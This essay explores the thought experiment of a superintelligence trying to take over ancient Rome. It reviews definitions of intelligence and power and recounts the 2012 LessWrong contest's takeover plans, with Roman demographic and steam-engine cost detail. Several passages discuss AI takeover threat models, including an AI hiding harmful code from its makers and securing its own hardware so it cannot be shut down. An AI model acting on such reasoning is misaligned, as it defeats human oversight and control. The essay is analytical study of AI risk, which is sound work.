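# Could a Superintelligence Have Conquered Ancient Rome? Intelligence, Strength and Other Sources of Power

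## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Could a superintelligence have conquered ancient Rome? This thought experiment comes from the debate about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). An agent far more intelligent than any human arrives in the Roman Empire around AD 1 with an ordinary human body. It must try to take control of the empire with no money, friends, weapons or standing in Roman law, and with no computers to break into or factories to direct. People began to argue over versions of this in 2012. In one version, in *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, Kruel imagined a hundred scientists and strategists in place of the single mind.

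The question is worth asking because many arguments for AI risk go from "much more intelligent than us" to "able to take power from us". The philosopher Nick Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009) credits humanity's dominant position on Earth to our brains rather than our muscles or teeth. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI risk, extends this idea to machines. It argues that humans have power over chimpanzees because we are smarter, that we would win a war against them even at equal numbers, and that a superintelligent AI could win against humans for similar reasons. Nobody can predict which moves the AI would make, just as a weaker player cannot predict Magnus Carlsen's chess moves, but the weaker player can still predict who will win. According to the site, this reasoning holds only where there are so many possible strategies that a better mind can find surprising ones,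 as it believes there are in the real world.

The step is easy to accept in a world full of computer networks. AISafety.info lists six ways an AI might take control: getting rich, persuading people, hacking, copying itself onto other machines, inventing new technology, and combining all of these. Hacking and copying need computers, as did the anonymous inventor of Bitcoin, the site's example of getting rich. Without computers, an agent could still trade, talk, invent and plan, which people have done in pursuit of power for thousands of years. Rome is useful to study because there is a record of who succeeded in these ways.

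The Rome scenario also leaves out advantages that a real AI would have. Bostrom pointed out that an artificial neuron can run a million times faster than a biological one, and that each new copy of a machine mind can start with everything its predecessors knew. The scenario allows only a single agent in a single body, with no copies, so a failure in Rome would not prove that an AI must fail today. The scenario can test how much an agent can achieve by thinking well when it has to get everything else from other people.

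### Superintelligence, and two senses of "intelligence"

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all domains of thought. In an early paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom included social skills among these domains, along with scientific creativity and general wisdom. A system that was brilliant at mathematics but couldn't hold a conversation would therefore not qualify. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a recent philosophy paper, uses Susan Schneider's term "savant" AI for a system like this, which is superhuman in a few applications and far below human level elsewhere. A savant AI in Rome might prove new theorems but be unable to support itself. The superintelligence in this thought experiment understands Romans better than they understand each other, and the open question is what it could gain from that understanding.

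"Intelligence" itself is the harder word, since people use it in two senses and slide between them.

In the broad sense, intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains. The best-known statement of this view is in *Universal Intelligence*, by the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007). They collected psychologists' definitions and found that these had in common an individual dealing with an environment, some notion of success, and an emphasis on learning, which implies that the environment can surprise the individual. They concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

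In the narrow sense, intelligence is skill at reasoning, learning, planning and solving problems, whether or not it brings success. Legg and Hutter quote a similar statement, signed by 52 experts, that lists these skills along with abstract thinking and the grasp of complex ideas. They see no conflict between this sense and their own. They treat intelligence as the *effect* of capacities like those the experts list, without specifying which capacities must produce it. This is sensible for a general theory of machines, since a machine might reach its goals by means that no human has.

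For the question about Rome it is fatal. Suppose that a wrestler with a loud voice and a rich uncle becomes emperor, while a gifted engineer dies in a ditch outside Ostia. Both wanted the throne. The wrestler got it, so on the broad measure the wrestler was the more intelligent of the two, at least where Rome is concerned. Whatever wins counts as intelligence, and then nothing in Roman history could ever tell against the claim that intelligence wins. (The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, follows the definition to the conclusion that Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.)

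The broad sense of intelligence requires success in a *wide range* of environments, so the wrestler's one lucky reign proves very little about his intelligence. But if a superintelligence is by definition an agent that reaches its goals nearly everywhere, then anyone who calls the newcomer superintelligent has already said that it does well in places like Rome, and the only question left is whether Rome is an exception.

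So the question has content only if intelligence is meant in the narrow sense: would an agent that reasons, learns and plans far better than anyone alive end up in charge? The writer Magnus Vinding (2017) draws the same distinction in *Response to a Conversation on “Intelligence”*. Replying to the claim that intelligence is humans' only advantage over lions, Vinding observes that a competent head on a body without arms or legs could not escape from lions, and could only think of the tools it would have liked to have. He argues that human dominance rests on upright walking, vocal cords, dexterous hands and a brain able to take in culture, and that the brain gets too much of the credit. The two senses of intelligence can also differ within one person. A comment on the forum post *disentangling competence and intelligence* notes that a highly intelligent person can be weak-willed, and so fail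 to do what they know would work.

Some definitions of intelligence fall between the narrow sense and the broad one. The companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defines intelligence by the work it does. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page on that site, divides this work into predicting what will happen and steering events toward a chosen outcome. Prediction is intelligence in the narrow sense, because we can score a forecast without knowing whether the forecaster got rich. Steering is ambiguous. If it means choosing the best available action, it is also narrow, and an agent in chains can steer superbly without getting free. If it means actually reaching the outcome, it is broad. An argument that measures AI's progress in one sense and its danger in the other skips the step between the two senses, which the Rome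 example could test.

### What power is made of

Once the definition of intelligence excludes success, power has to be defined separately. In an essay that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor blame the "slippery" word "intelligence" for much confusion about AI and would replace it with two concepts, capability and power.

Power is the ability to get what one wants done, including through other people and against opposition. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) distinguishes power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things oneself, from power-over, the capacity to make other people do what they otherwise would not. An exceptional athlete or inventor has a good deal of power-to, but ruling an empire depends almost entirely on power-over. A takeover means gaining control of a state against the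 will of its rulers and keeping that control, so even a very clever adviser has not taken over if the emperor can dismiss them.

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave a useful list of the sources of power in *Leviathan* (1651). The chapter *Of Power, Worth, Dignity, Honour, and Worthiness* defines a man's power as his present means to obtain some future good, and divides it into two kinds. Natural power is eminence in the faculties of body or mind, such as strength, looks, prudence, skill in the arts, eloquence, generosity and noble birth. Instrumental power, such as riches, reputation, friends and good luck, is what people acquire through natural power "or by fortune" and then use to acquire more. An earlier list of acquired powers, quoted in the article *Hobbes and the Question of Power*, also includes "place of authority", which mattered a great deal in Rome.

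Hobbes argues that power helps its holder gain more power, as a falling body gathers speed. Success brings a reputation for wisdom or luck, which attracts followers, who bring more success. For a clever stranger, then, the hard part is getting started, and a small advantage early on may matter more than a large one later. Luck alone can also provide that start.

Hobbes also held that the greatest human power is the combined power of many people, united by consent in one person who can direct it. Having servants or friends is power, because they are "strengths united". No natural gift comes close to this. Three chapters later, Hobbes wrote that even the weakest man can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining with others. This limits the power of intelligence as well as strength, because a man of genius is no harder to kill than anyone else.

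Hobbes also calls the sciences "small power", because only people who already have a good measure of science can recognise it in someone else. Fortification and engines of war do bring power, but onlookers credit the craftsman who built the engine and forget the mathematics behind it. This would be a problem for a superintelligence in Rome, because nobody there could see its mind for what it was. They could see a man who gave good advice, spoke well or made a weapon that worked, and they would value him, as Hobbes says of all men, according to what they needed him for at the time.

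Hobbes's division, with a few additions, yields the list of rivals against which to measure intelligence.

| Source of power | What it covers | Place in Hobbes's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence, narrow sense | Reasoning, learning, planning, solving problems | Natural: prudence, arts |
| Non-cognitive abilities | Strength, stamina, looks, voice, courage, emotional stability, drive | Natural: strength, "form" |
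| Charm | Winning people's liking and trust | Natural: close to eloquence |
| Starting resources | What the agent has on arrival apart from its abilities: money, name, legal status, allies, weapons | Mostly instrumental |
| Inherited knowledge | What a person learns from a culture that earlier generations built up, as opposed to what that person works out alone | No separate place |
| Infrastructure | The mines, workshops, trained workers, transport and suppliers that an invention needs before anyone can make it | No separate place |

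Nobility belongs with starting resources, although Hobbes lists it under natural power. A family name is not an ability, and *Of Power, Worth, Dignity, Honour, and Worthiness* itself says that nobility is power only where the state grants it privileges. Charm depends partly on understanding people, which is thinking, and partly on a face and a voice, which are not. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, a forum essay, makes a similar observation about politicians: people don't usually have the mental side of charisma in mind when they speak of intelligence, so politicians may be smarter than they look. The case for intelligence is much easier to make if all of charm counts as intelligence, and too hard if none of it does.

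### Three questions in place of one

"Would intelligence have conquered Rome?" runs together three questions with different answers.

*Does intelligence help at all?* The answer is yes if a more intelligent agent has a better chance of conquering Rome than a less intelligent one with the same body, money and friends. That chance could still be tiny. Going from one in ten million to one in a thousand is an enormous help, but the agent would still fail 999 times in 1,000.

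*Does it help more than an equally extreme gift of another kind?* Here the agent competes with someone just as exceptional in strength, looks, courage or wealth. Among humans, "equally extreme" can mean equally rare, so the cleverest person in a million can be compared with the strongest in a million. Rarity among humans provides no scale for abilities beyond the human range. Legg and Hutter note that an IQ score only places a person relative to a larger group, with 100 as the average, and so cannot measure machines that might outperform people many times over. A fair physical rival to a superintelligence would have to exceed the best athlete by as much as the superintelligence exceeds the best thinker. Nobody knows how to measure that distance, so evidence from real people can answer this question only for the human range.

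*Is intelligence enough for takeover?* A yes answer means that intelligence would reliably win control of Rome, even with an ordinary body and almost no starting resources. Intelligence would then be a decisive advantage, one large enough to win whatever the other side has. The strongest arguments about AI depend on this claim. A history of brilliant men who rose to power cannot establish it alone, because such a history leaves out those who did not rise.

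### The Roman state around AD 1

Augustus, the first emperor, ruled Rome in AD 1. Karl Julius Beloch, who pioneered the study of ancient populations in the 1880s, put the empire's population in AD 14 at 54 million, and Bruce Frier, in the *Cambridge Ancient History*, put it at about 45 million. Citizens were a minority. Augustus's own record of his reign, the *Res Gestae*, gives 4,937,000 of them in the census of AD 14, roughly one inhabitant in ten if the figure includes women and children. Some historians think it covers only adult men, which would make the share a good deal larger.

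The army had 28 legions until AD 9, when German tribes destroyed three. The historian Tacitus lists where the remaining 25 were stationed in AD 23, with eight on the Rhine and none in Italy. A legion had about 5,000 men at full strength, so 28 legions had some 140,000. Tacitus adds that the auxiliary units, in which non-citizens served, were not much weaker in total. The whole army therefore had somewhat under 300,000 soldiers, or one for every 150 to 200 inhabitants. The Praetorian Guard, which Tacitus lists as nine cohorts, was stationed near the emperor.

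Augustus governed the frontier provinces that held nearly all the legions, using deputies he chose himself. He controlled Egypt and its grain so closely that senators needed permission to enter. He could veto the acts of other magistrates and propose laws. He was also far richer than anyone else. The *Res Gestae* records a single payment of 170 million sesterces from his own fortune into a fund for retiring soldiers, at a time when an ordinary legionary earned about 900 sesterces a year. No law specified who would succeed him.

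Legal status limited a person's access to all of this. Only citizens could join the legions or stand for office. Citizenship also gave some protection from officials. In the Acts of the Apostles, set some decades later, a Roman officer in Jerusalem calls off a flogging when he learns that Paul is a citizen, and says that his own citizenship cost him a lot of money. Freed slaves of citizens usually became citizens but could not hold the magistracies at Rome. Above the ordinary citizens were the equestrians, who needed property worth 400,000 sesterces, and the senators, who numbered about 600. According to the historian Cassius Dio, a senator needed at least a million sesterces, which was more than a thousand years of a legionary's pay. Senators commanded the legions, except in Egypt, where Augustus trusted only equestrians.

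A would-be ruler could therefore succeed with the support of a few hundred senators and officers, and the soldiers who obeyed them, without winning over 50 million people. But these were the people a penniless foreigner was least likely to meet.

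## The 2012 exercise: one person with all human knowledge arrives in AD 1

The Roman question started as a side argument in a dispute about charity. In March 2012 Alexander Kruel, who posted as XiXiDu on the reasoning and AI forum LessWrong, asked whether people should give money to the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that worked on the risks of advanced AI. In *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* he argued that the case for giving depended on a long chain of premises all being true. One was that a machine could overpower humanity just by running a simple algorithm very fast. To show why he doubted this, Kruel imagined sending 100 world-famous scientists and military strategists back in time and asked whether they could easily wipe away the Roman Empire.

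In Kruel's analogy, the experts stand for the resources an AI starts with, their knowledge for whatever the AI could work out by thinking, and Rome for society today. He even let the experts have machine guns, to stand for the AI's supercomputer. He argued that the Romans would adapt and the ammunition would run out. The experts couldn't make modern equipment to replace it, because producing something like a smartphone takes a whole technological civilisation, and they would have left theirs behind. He thought that saying an AI with more processing power could simply do more things was like saying the hundred experts could simply build more machine guns.

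The first reply pointed out that a few hundred Spaniards had done something similar in Mexico. Another reader thought Kruel had picked the wrong hundred people, and would instead have sent people who could found a religion, along with healers, diplomats with bribes, technicians and teachers. This reader's plan was to draw Rome's allies away without ever fighting the legions. Another argument was that a mind running on a fast computer might have thousands of years, by its own clock, to devise a plan before humans noticed anything. The reply was that the plan might then need a century of work by other people, which faster thinking would do little to shorten.

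### Alexander's rules

On 14 March the blogger Scott Alexander, then posting as Yvain, turned the question into a contest. He replaced the hundred experts with one person and asked the forum's readers how they would take over Rome in that person's place. These were the rules:

- The newcomer arrives in AD 1, anywhere in the world, but can't gain anything from the manner of arrival, such as appearing in a flash of light during a religious ritual.
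- The newcomer has no Roman citizenship and no other legal record.
- The newcomer keeps their own body, including sex, height and fitness. They wear clothes of the period, bring no objects, and may have enough money to live like a patrician for a year.
- The newcomer knows everything that humans knew in 2012, speaks Latin and every other language of the day, orates as well as Cicero or Demosthenes, and has the tactical genius of Caesar or Napoleon. Their willpower is infinite, so they need no rest beyond ordinary sleep.
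- The newcomer wins by becoming emperor, with most Romans acknowledging it, or by controlling a state that conquers the city of Rome. Dying first, even of old age, counts as losing.

Alexander called this person "intellectually near-perfect", but only some of the person's advantages are intelligence in the narrow sense. The science and engineering of 2012 are inherited knowledge. Infinite willpower is drive, a non-cognitive ability, and one commenter thought it was most of what anyone would need to take over the world today. Oratory depends partly on voice. A good plan for this person might therefore succeed for reasons that have little to do with reasoning well, so each plan has to be examined to see which advantages it relies on.

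(One entrant asked whether seducing an emperor and ruling through him would earn points. It would bring a great deal of power, but under Alexander's rules the puppet would be the winner.)

### An estate in Spain

In the most detailed plan, the newcomer buys a plantation in Spain, which the entrant considered a poor backwater and a source of army recruits. The newcomer introduces the horse collar, a better plough, fertiliser made from charcoal and baked pig manure, insecticide, wind-driven irrigation and penicillin. Harvests rise, the workers' children stop dying, and within a year or two the newcomer is rich and the neighbours believe the gods favour the place.

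The money then pays for workshops. They make sprung wagons that carry goods faster than anyone else's, engines that run on fuel made from olive oil, and the Girandoni air rifle, a 20-shot weapon that armies first used in the 1780s. Light aircraft for scouting follow in the third or fourth year. The entrant reckoned that 800 soldiers in forty motorised wagons, with a few aircraft overhead, could match a legion. Meanwhile the owner trades, lends money, waits for the emperor to attack first so that the war looks like self-defence, and conquers Rome within five to ten years.

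In a one-year version, four hundred riflemen raid small towns for supplies, drive to Rome, kill the emperor and put their leader on the throne. One critic thought this was probably the better way to become emperor, although surviving the following year would be hard.

Suppose that Roman smiths could make all of this. The plan still has to get past a seller, a neighbour and a governor.

A critic asked where the money for a plantation would come from, and the entrant replied that he had assumed the year's allowance would be worth some land, since Romans held their wealth in land. Columella, a farming writer from Spain who worked some decades later, expected money to earn 6 per cent a year and priced vineyard land at 1,000 sesterces a iugerum, about a quarter of a hectare. At that rate of return, a senator with the minimum fortune of a million sesterces had roughly 60,000 a year to live on.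 That would buy about 15 hectares at Columella's price, with nothing left for workers, oxen or tools. Poor land would have been cheaper, but the irrigation alone needed a lot of capital, and another commenter doubted that machines could pay for themselves where peasants worked for so little.

The critic invented the neighbour, Avaritus, who is ambitious, greedy and moderately clever. The entrant had foreseen theft and left gunpowder out of his plan because a few enemies with rockets could destroy the wagons. He meant to keep his smiths in luxury, under guards with orders to kill any who tried to defect. But Avaritus can see that a worthless estate has become rich, and he can bribe a guard, hire away a smith or steal a finished gun without understanding how an air rifle works.

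The entrant answered that knowing about a weapon is very different from being able to make it. Each worker would learn a single step and check the part against a notched gauge, without knowing what the part was for. A skilled smith with a stolen rifle would need up to a year to copy it, and by the time rivals had caught up, the estate would have moved on to explosives. This answer is fair for rifles but works much less well for pulleys and banking, which people can copy by watching. The critic also pointed out that the plan called for both secrecy and rapid trade with the whole region.

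The governor is harder to deal with, because a guarded workshop full of smiths would look suspicious to him whatever they were making. Another critic predicted that the owner would start training soldiers, the emperor would send an envoy to collect the weapons, and the owner would refuse, then refuse a summons to court and become a rebel. The entrant hoped to put this off for three or four years by hiding the number of troops and by demonstrating the rifles with weak charges and clay bullets, so that they seemed good only for scaring off robbers. The critic was half persuaded, and suggested telling the governor the truth and promising him a rich province in the East. He also warned that winning one battle would not be enough, since the Romans had fought on after Hannibal destroyed one of their largest armies at Cannae in 216 BC. The entrant's 800 men were supposed to match one legion, and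 Tacitus lists three in Spain alone for AD 23.

Going to the emperor openly was also dangerous. A commenter recalled the story of a craftsman who showed Tiberius a glass vessel that dented instead of breaking when he threw it down. Tiberius asked whether anyone else knew how to make it, and when the man said no, had him killed. Pliny the Elder, one of the Roman writers who passed on a version of the story, thought it was widely told but not certain to be true.

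Most of the estate's success comes from inherited knowledge, and the money that Alexander allowed paid for the estate. Intelligence in the narrow sense shows in the order of the steps and in tricks like the clay bullets. A good deal also depends on whether the governor is lazy or corrupt, which the newcomer can find out in advance but can't choose.

### A prophet on Rhodes

A shorter plan begins on the Greek island of Rhodes, where the future emperor Tiberius was living in AD 1 after withdrawing from public life. The newcomer claims to come from the future and proves it by foretelling the next few years, including the deaths of the two young men Augustus had adopted as his heirs, which will leave Tiberius next in line. The newcomer warns Tiberius that he will be a miserable and unpopular emperor, and persuades him to return to Rome only if he can name the newcomer as his heir. As chief adviser,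 the newcomer wins over the public with inventions and a Latin translation of *The Lord of the Rings*. Tiberius then goes back to Rhodes and leaves the newcomer in charge. Nobody dares to kill the newcomer, because that would bring Tiberius back, and when Tiberius dies the newcomer becomes emperor.

The early steps are more plausible than they look, because something close to them happened. According to Tacitus, Tiberius consulted fortune-tellers on Rhodes, in a house above a cliff, and had a servant throw the unconvincing ones into the sea. An astrologer named Thrasyllus foretold that Tiberius would rule. Tiberius then asked what the stars showed for Thrasyllus, who trembled and said he was in great danger at that moment. Tiberius embraced him and kept him as a close friend. So a clever stranger with a reputation for prophecy could win a future emperor's trust, although Thrasyllus never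 became his heir.

The later steps also have a less encouraging parallel. In AD 26 Tiberius withdrew to an island, in this case Capri, and left much of the business of Rome to Sejanus, the commander of the Praetorian Guard. Sejanus had what the plan promises, along with several thousand soldiers, but neither protected him from Tiberius. In AD 31 the emperor denounced him in a letter read to the Senate, and Sejanus was executed the same day.

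Tiberius also could not give the empire to anyone he liked. He had a son, and he had adopted his nephew Germanicus, as Augustus required before adopting Tiberius himself in AD 4. A stranger would have had to displace both of these heirs.

This plan depends almost entirely on foreknowledge. The newcomer uses it to decide where to go and whom to flatter, and to supply proof. But each success changes history a little and makes that foreknowledge less reliable, as commenters noted about a similar proposal to back the winning side in every Roman power struggle for fifteen years. Even the weather would soon be different, and with it the results of naval battles. Gaius, one of the two heirs, died from a wound he received at a siege in Armenia, and a small disturbance might have saved him. Another entrant would have gone to China and foretold a change in the course of the Yellow River, which is a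 safer prediction because the newcomer's arrival would hardly affect the river. That entrant also wanted to use a plot at the Han court in AD 3, which the newcomer's arrival could easily disrupt.

The one large task for intelligence on Rhodes is persuading Tiberius to give away an empire after the prophecies have convinced him he will get it.

### The respectable career

One commenter thought that the other entrants had underestimated politics. Romans would not accept an emperor who couldn't pass for a citizen, so the newcomer should claim to be a citizen's illegitimate child, which nobody could check. A woman, or anyone too dark or too fair to be believed, would need to conquer Rome from outside or rule from behind the throne. A man who looked the part would make a fortune in business, get a leading family to adopt him, marry into another, and enter public service, which with luck would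 lead to command of an army. The commenter warned against being adopted by or marrying into the Julians, Augustus's family.

This plan involves no secret army and no machines that a neighbour could steal. It also suits a superior mind better than the other plans do, because judging people well and thinking ahead help year after year in trade, friendship and public office, and a failed business deal doesn't kill anyone. Foreknowledge still helps, as in the advice about the Julians, many of whom died violently.

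But the first step is a lie about legal status, which the Romans took seriously. Half a century later the emperor Claudius had men beheaded for posing as citizens, according to his biographer Suetonius. Only someone of the right sex and appearance could even try, and thinking can't change either. The career also takes decades, and the newcomer has only one lifetime. At the end of it the newcomer is a rich, well-connected general, as a number of Romans already were, and would still have to do what any ambitious Roman general had to do to become emperor.

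### Horsemen from beyond the frontier

In the last plan, the newcomer works entirely outside Roman society. He or she finds a people on the edge of the empire with good horses and poor leaders, and teaches them to ride and fight like the thirteenth-century Mongols. After spending a couple of decades building up their strength, the newcomer invades at a low point in the reign of Tiberius (AD 14 to 37). Someone else proposed also giving the riders stirrups.

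Critics objected that the Mongols' bows were hard to make and took constant practice to use, and that Rome beat its neighbours mainly through organisation and discipline, which the plan had no way to counter. One critic added that a stranger would struggle to get even a few tribesmen to take advice, let alone orders. I think this is the plan's weakest point, and the career of a real enemy of Rome supports the objection.

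Arminius, who led the German tribes that destroyed three legions in AD 9, was a chief's son, a Roman citizen and a former Roman officer. He had standing among his own people, which the newcomer lacks, and he knew the Romans from having served with them. He still never came near the city of Rome, and his own relatives killed him about twelve years after his victory.

In this entry, the tactics come from inherited knowledge, and Alexander's rules grant the newcomer skill as a general. The newcomer would have to use intelligence to gain authority over the tribe, but the entrant did not explain how.

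### Getting started

Several commenters raised the difficulty of winning support. One was fairly sure that modern engineering, medicine and weapons would make it trivial to defeat the Romans, given enough helpers, but thought that people today know very little about gaining control of others that the Romans didn't already know. Another pointed out that anyone without a base of support is an easy target.

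Someone pasted in advice from the economist Tyler Cowen, who had been even more pessimistic. In Marginal Revolution's *Time travel back to 1000 A.D*, a marketing professor asks for survival tips in case he lands in western Europe around the year 1000 with only his clothes and his knowledge. Cowen hopes the professor is wearing an expensive gold wedding ring, and tells him to keep his mouth shut, find someone to look after him for a few days or weeks, and then seek work at the local church. Cowen expects the man's labour to be worth little even after he learns the language. Economics and quantum mechanics won't help him as a strong back would, and nobody will understand his notation even if he can prove Euler's theorem from memory. Cowen later wrote, in a passage that Econlib quotes, that London in 1700 would hardly be easier, because patrons would be hard to find and he would expect to end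 up on a subsistence wage.

Cowen was advising an ordinary professor, who lacks the languages, eloquence and money that Alexander's newcomer has. Cowen's point about patrons still applies to the newcomer because people who don't know science are poor judges of it, as Hobbes warned.

One sceptic in the contest thought about the clever people he knew and couldn't picture many of them succeeding, because too many things had to go right. He concluded that a time traveller would have a much better chance than the average Roman, "just not a good one". For example, if a plan has six independent steps, each with a 70 per cent chance of working, the whole plan works about 12 per cent of the time. If the newcomer can try each step twice, the figure rises to 57 per cent. A more intelligent person can improve the odds at each step and also choose steps that allow a second attempt. The merchant can try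 again after a failure, but the rebel in Spain and the prophet above the cliff probably can't.

### Making the newcomer more like an AI

Alexander's rules allowed the Rhodes plan, but a commenter wanted to ban plans like it because the exercise was supposed to be about an AI that emerges in our own world, which would not know the future. Other commenters proposed giving the newcomer a perfect memory and the ability to calculate like a machine, or offered extra credit for plans that used no knowledge of specific events. One changed the goal to doing as much harm as possible without spreading disease, with harm judged by what the people of the first century would want on reflection.

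Removing foreknowledge ruins the Rhodes plan and weakens the career plan a little. It barely affects the plan for an estate in Spain, which relies on technology. But an AI would lack that technological advantage too. An AI built today might know everything in our libraries, but the people it would have to defeat collectively know it as well. A closer analogy to an AI would be a newcomer with a far better mind than anyone alive who knows only what was known somewhere in the world in AD 1. That newcomer might still reinvent a good deal, but would have to do the experiments first. Of the four plans, only the career plan would look much the same.

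### Is Rome an upper bound?

Alexander named two differences between the Roman case and the AI case. First, an AI would have a real advantage in intelligence, whereas people in 2012 were not much more intelligent than the Romans, only somewhat better informed and better equipped. A commenter replied that the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores during the twentieth century, might make the claim about people in 2012 false. Second, a technological civilisation gives a genius many more ways to cause chaos. Someone today might combine a few existing technologies into a superweapon, which the ancient astronomer Ptolemy could not have done, and Rome had no nuclear launch system to hack. Both differences make the AI's task easier than the newcomer's, so Alexander suggested that Rome might serve as an upper bound on the difficulty of an AI takeover.

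If the difficulty of taking Rome is an upper bound on the difficulty of taking over the modern world, a reliable way to take Rome would imply that an AI could take over the modern world, but failure in Rome would leave the question open. Kruel wanted to argue from failure in Rome to failure today, which would require Rome to be the easier target.

In some respects, the newcomer's task seems easier than an AI's would be today. The Romans were very easy to surprise. Nobody in Spain was on guard against air rifles, and the newcomer already knows two thousand years of such surprises. An AI would have to use its intelligence to discover its own, against opponents who have laboratories, computers and some warning, though it might well succeed.

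An AI also runs on machines that other people own, power and repair, a dependence that *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* emphasises. Kruel argued that an AI would need either the help of a whole technological civilisation or control of advanced nanotechnology, meaning machines that could build almost anything from tiny parts. He also expected its makers to be watching and to notice any plan for world domination by inspecting its code. Readers disputed that last claim, since large programs are hard to understand and harmful code can be made to look innocent. The dependence on hardware is harder to dismiss. The newcomer, by contrast, needs only food and somewhere to sleep, can walk away from trouble, and cannot be switched off.

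The 2012 exercise also sets a larger goal than Alexander's scenario, in which the newcomer can win by taking one city. When readers brought up the Spanish conquest of Mexico, Kruel answered that an AI that wiped out Washington would still not rule the world.

So the bound holds only under certain conditions. If an AI had secured its own machines and could invent things that surprised us as much as an air rifle would have surprised a legionary, Alexander's two differences would probably make Rome the harder target. Rome might be the easier target for an AI that still depended on people who could shut it down.

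Kruel was unhappy with the discussion. He complained that he had already explained himself about ten times, and that he had wanted people to think about how an AI would take over the world in practice, "rather than just claiming it will use magic". A reader retorted that he had only made them think about how to take over Rome with modern technology. That was true, but the contest did produce some of the practical thinking Kruel wanted, because once an entrant's plan mentioned guards, a critic could ask who would bribe them.

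Kruel did agree that an AI that already had advanced nanotechnology could take over the world. Another reader asked whether the AI would then just need to invent the technology and convince some people to manufacture it. Those are separate tasks, and the estate in Spain had run into trouble with the second.

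## What a person who knew modern technology could build in Rome

Most plans in the 2012 contest began with an invention, and the estate in Spain needed about ten of them. In another LessWrong discussion, about whether an AI could quickly turn intelligence into overwhelming power, a commenter expanded on Kruel's point about smartphones, arguing that the ten smartest scientists alive today could not build an iPhone in Rome. A phone needs a processor, which has to be made in a factory. The factory needs electricity, metals and plastics, which come from power stations, mines and refineries, and all of these need trained people working full-time. Somebody has to feed those people, and some government has to organise them. The commenter allowed that Rome might have supplied the government, but estimated that the scientists would need a century or so, at best, to create the rest from scratch.

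The essay *cultural accumulation* considers the same problem with easier objects in the year 1200. A modern person could probably demonstrate the idea of a bicycle, with help from people who already knew how to cast iron, shape wood and work leather. It is less clear whether anyone would pay for the result or could ride it. An engineer who designs microwave ovens could not introduce them, because they depend on too many layers of other technology.

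The commenter concluded from the iPhone example that a new technology can't be too far ahead of what everyone else already uses. The example proves little by itself, since nobody needs an iPhone to take over Rome. How far ahead a technology can be depends on infrastructure, and Rome had a good deal of it. The essay *romae industriae* lists huge cities fed by grain from distant provinces, advances in hydraulics and metalworking, and a stable government that respected property. Four inventions much simpler than a phone give a better idea of where the limit lay.

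### The steam engine

The Romans knew that steam could turn things. In the first century, Hero of Alexandria described the aeolipile, a hollow ball that spins as steam escapes from it. *Why No Roman Industrial Revolution?* (Devereaux, 2022) points out that it had no practical use, because it burned a lot of fuel for very little power and repeatedly needed more cold water. The first commercially successful steam engine was Thomas Newcomen's, installed in 1712 to pump water out of a mine near Dudley in the English Midlands.

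The piston of Newcomen's engine sat in an upright cylinder and hung from one end of a rocking beam. The pump rods hung from the other end, and their weight pulled the piston up while steam filled the cylinder. A jet of cold water then condensed the steam, leaving a partial vacuum, and the pressure of the outside air, rather than the steam, pushed the piston down and lifted the pump rods.

Devereaux argues that the Romans couldn't have built this engine even from drawings. Europeans had spent three centuries learning to make strong metal cylinders because they wanted better cannon, and the Romans had no cannon. They would have had to develop new techniques or cast every part in bronze, which has its own problems. *Why no Roman Industrial Revolution?*, a reply to Devereaux from The Roots of Progress, adds that Rome lacked cast iron and even some basic mechanical linkages.

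The first engines were cruder than these objections suggest. According to *The Steam Engine of Thomas Newcomen* (Rolt and Allen, 1977), the cylinder was brass, and workmen smoothed the inside by hand because no machine could do it. The boiler was copper with a lead dome, the beam was oak, and leather or hemp under a layer of water sealed the piston. The piston was usually cast iron, but bronze would probably have worked. The boiler didn't have to be strong because the steam was barely above atmospheric pressure. Roman craftsmen worked with all of these materials except cast iron, and they made bronze pumps with pistons and valves. Those pumps were only a few inches across, though, while the Dudley cylinder was 21 inches wide and nearly 8 feet tall. A Roman founder might have managed a cylinder that size after a number of expensive failures.

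Devereaux's better objection is that the Romans would have had to bring fuel to the engine. The English had cleared most of their forests and burned coal at home, so they dug deep coal mines, which flooded. An engine pumping out a coal mine could waste fuel because the fuel was right next to it. The Romans burned mainly wood and charcoal, and their deep mines were mostly for precious metals. Devereaux thinks adding more men or animals would have made more sense.

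### What a day's pumping would cost

Enough Roman prices survive to check this. According to The Hopkin Thomas Project's *The Newcomen Engine*, the Dudley engine raised 10 gallons of water (100 pounds) by 153 feet, 12 times a minute. That is 183,600 foot-pounds a minute (a foot-pound is the work of lifting one pound by one foot), or about 264 million in 24 hours.

*A treatise on the cornish pumping engine* reports that fifteen engines that the engineer John Smeaton studied at Newcastle in 1769 averaged 5.59 million foot-pounds per bushel of coal. At that rate, a day's pumping would have taken about 47 bushels, or 1.8 tonnes at 84 pounds per bushel. The engine of 1712 probably used more.

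The prices come from an edict of the emperor Diocletian in AD 301, which set maximum prices for more than 1,200 goods and services (Kropff, 2016, *An English translation of the Edict on Maximum Prices*). The edict is three centuries too late and followed heavy inflation, but the comparison depends only on relative prices. A wagonload of firewood, 1,200 Roman pounds, cost up to 150 denarii. Wood gives roughly half as much heat as the same weight of coal, so the engine would burn 3.6 tonnes of wood a day, or about nine wagonloads.

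The same work is about 5.6 horsepower, using James Watt's definition of 33,000 foot-pounds a minute. But horses have to rest. Thomas Savery, who sold an earlier kind of steam pump, estimated in 1702 that keeping two horses always at work meant owning ten or twelve (quoted in Ptak (2009), *the incredible and useless dog engines of 1895 and 1939 continued*). By Savery's ratio, the mine would need 28 to 33 horses. Feeding each one 20 Roman pounds of hay and five litres of barley a day would cost about 27 denarii a day.

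A labourer can sustain perhaps a tenth of a horsepower through an eight-hour shift, so three shifts would take about 170 men. The edict allows a farm labourer 25 denarii a day plus his keep. Slaves would get no wages, but each would eat nearly 7 denarii's worth of wheat a day on the ration Cato the Elder recommended, about four modii (35 litres) a month.

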